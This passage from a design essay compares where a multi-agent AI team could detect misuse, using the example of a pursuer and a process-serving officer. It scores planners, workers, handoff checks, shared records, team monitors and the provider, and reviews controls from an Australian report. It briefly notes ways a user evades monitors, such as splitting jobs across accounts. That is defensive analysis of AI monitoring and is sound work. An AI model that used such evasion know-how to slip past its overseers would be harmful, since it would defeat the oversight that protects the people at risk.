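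The officer could prove the errand in a similar way. Reid and colleagues describe credentials that confirm a claim without revealing the details behind it. For example, a buyer could prove they have enough money without showing their account balance. A court could issue a credential confirming that its holder may deliver papers to this person, without disclosing what the case is about. The pursuer would have no such credential, but neither would an old friend planning a real surprise visit, so its absence would be only weak evidence of harmful intent.

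### Comparing six placements

The table scores six places where recognition could happen in the running example. The scores apply when one company runs the whole team, the pursuer describes the job as a surprise visit, and the officer describes theirs truthfully. The career worker finds the court order in both jobs, and the journey worker has the traveller's name. The scores are judgements rather than measurements, with 2 for good, 1 for fair and 0 for poor. A high score for cost means the check is cheap, and a high score for privacy means it exposes little data.

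| Placement | Evidence | Knowledge | Independence | Timing | Cost | Privacy | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Worker | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Handoff check | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared record | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor of the team | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Provider | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Adding up each row would be a mistake, because a good score for cost can't make up for having no evidence or no power to act.

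The planner can refuse before any work starts, without an extra system, but here it has two believable stories and will probably accept both.

The career worker sees the order in both jobs, so refusing would obstruct the officer as much as the pursuer. The journey worker has a name that it has no reason to find suspicious.

The four subtasks are the same in both jobs, so a check at delegation can't use them to tell the jobs apart. A check on the career worker's return could find the order if it read the worker's sources, but the traveller's name is in another worker's context. To compare the order with the name, the check would have to keep information from one handoff while examining the next, which would make it a simple monitor of the team.

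A shared record can hold both facts if the software copies the workers' full traces into it, but something still has to read the record and compare them.

A monitor that reads all the traces, not just the planner's, can make the comparison. The names match in the pursuer's job but not in the officer's. This monitor is the only one of the six likely to tell the two jobs apart in time, provided the software holds the finished plan until the monitor has read the traces.

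The provider (the company that runs the models) can reach the same conclusion and also draw on evidence from earlier sessions and other accounts. But an investigation may take days, and the pursuer, who needs the plan only once, may already have it by then. If the pursuer splits the job across several accounts, a stateful monitor at the provider may be the only one of the six that can still connect the parts.

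Based on the table, combining two checks might use less compute. When a worker returns its result, a small check could read the worker's sources for facts about a person's safety, such as a court order. If it found one, the software would hold the job while a more capable monitor read all the traces and the user's original words. The officer would get the plan after a slightly longer wait, and the pursuer would not get it.

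This combination is untested. It would also fail if there were no news report, if the pursuer travelled under another name, or if nobody booked a ticket through the team.

### Comparison with the Australian report

Reid and colleagues wrote their August 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Many of their controls belong to one of the six placements, but the report explicitly excludes failures in which a person breaks the agreed rules. The table shows how some of the controls would affect the pursuer's job.

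| Control | Main purpose | Effect on the pursuer's job |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs on a fixed form | Prevent misunderstandings between agents | Depends on what the form asks |
| Comparing the final result with the user's task | Catch errors that pass from agent to agent | None, because the plan is what the user wanted |
| New authorisation for each sensitive action | Stop agents from misusing one another's permissions | None, because the user authorises everything |
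| A log of the whole chain of work | Trace the cause of a failure | Preserves both facts for a monitor |
| A shutdown signal that also reaches the workers | Prevent workers from continuing unsupervised | Lets a monitor stop all five agents |
| Monitoring across organisations | Find patterns that no participant can see alone | Might help if the job is spread over several companies |

The controls that would not hinder the pursuer all define correct behaviour as doing what the user wants. The useful controls preserve evidence or let someone stop the work.

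Using fixed forms for requests between agents could help or hinder. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company assistant for a trip to Sydney. When the assistant passes on the request as ordinary text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty departure-airport field makes the booking agent stop and ask.

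If a form asked the career worker only for job titles and dates, the worker would have nowhere to report the court order. Designers could add fields for the user's relation to the person, the reason for the visit, and anything a worker finds about the person's safety. The officer could complete these easily. The pursuer could still lie, but would have to make specific claims that a monitor could check against the workers' findings.

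According to the report, it isn't always possible to choose where to place a monitor. An organisation that governs every agent can put one anywhere. Organisations that work together under agreed rules have to arrange shared identities and logs beforehand. On the open internet, no platform stands between the participants, so nobody can monitor them all.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing human reviewers by inserting known failures into their work and counting how many they catch. For misuse, designers should insert cases in pairs, one like the pursuer's and one like the officer's. A reviewer who stops both may be reacting only to the court order, but would get a perfect score on a test that contained only harmful cases.
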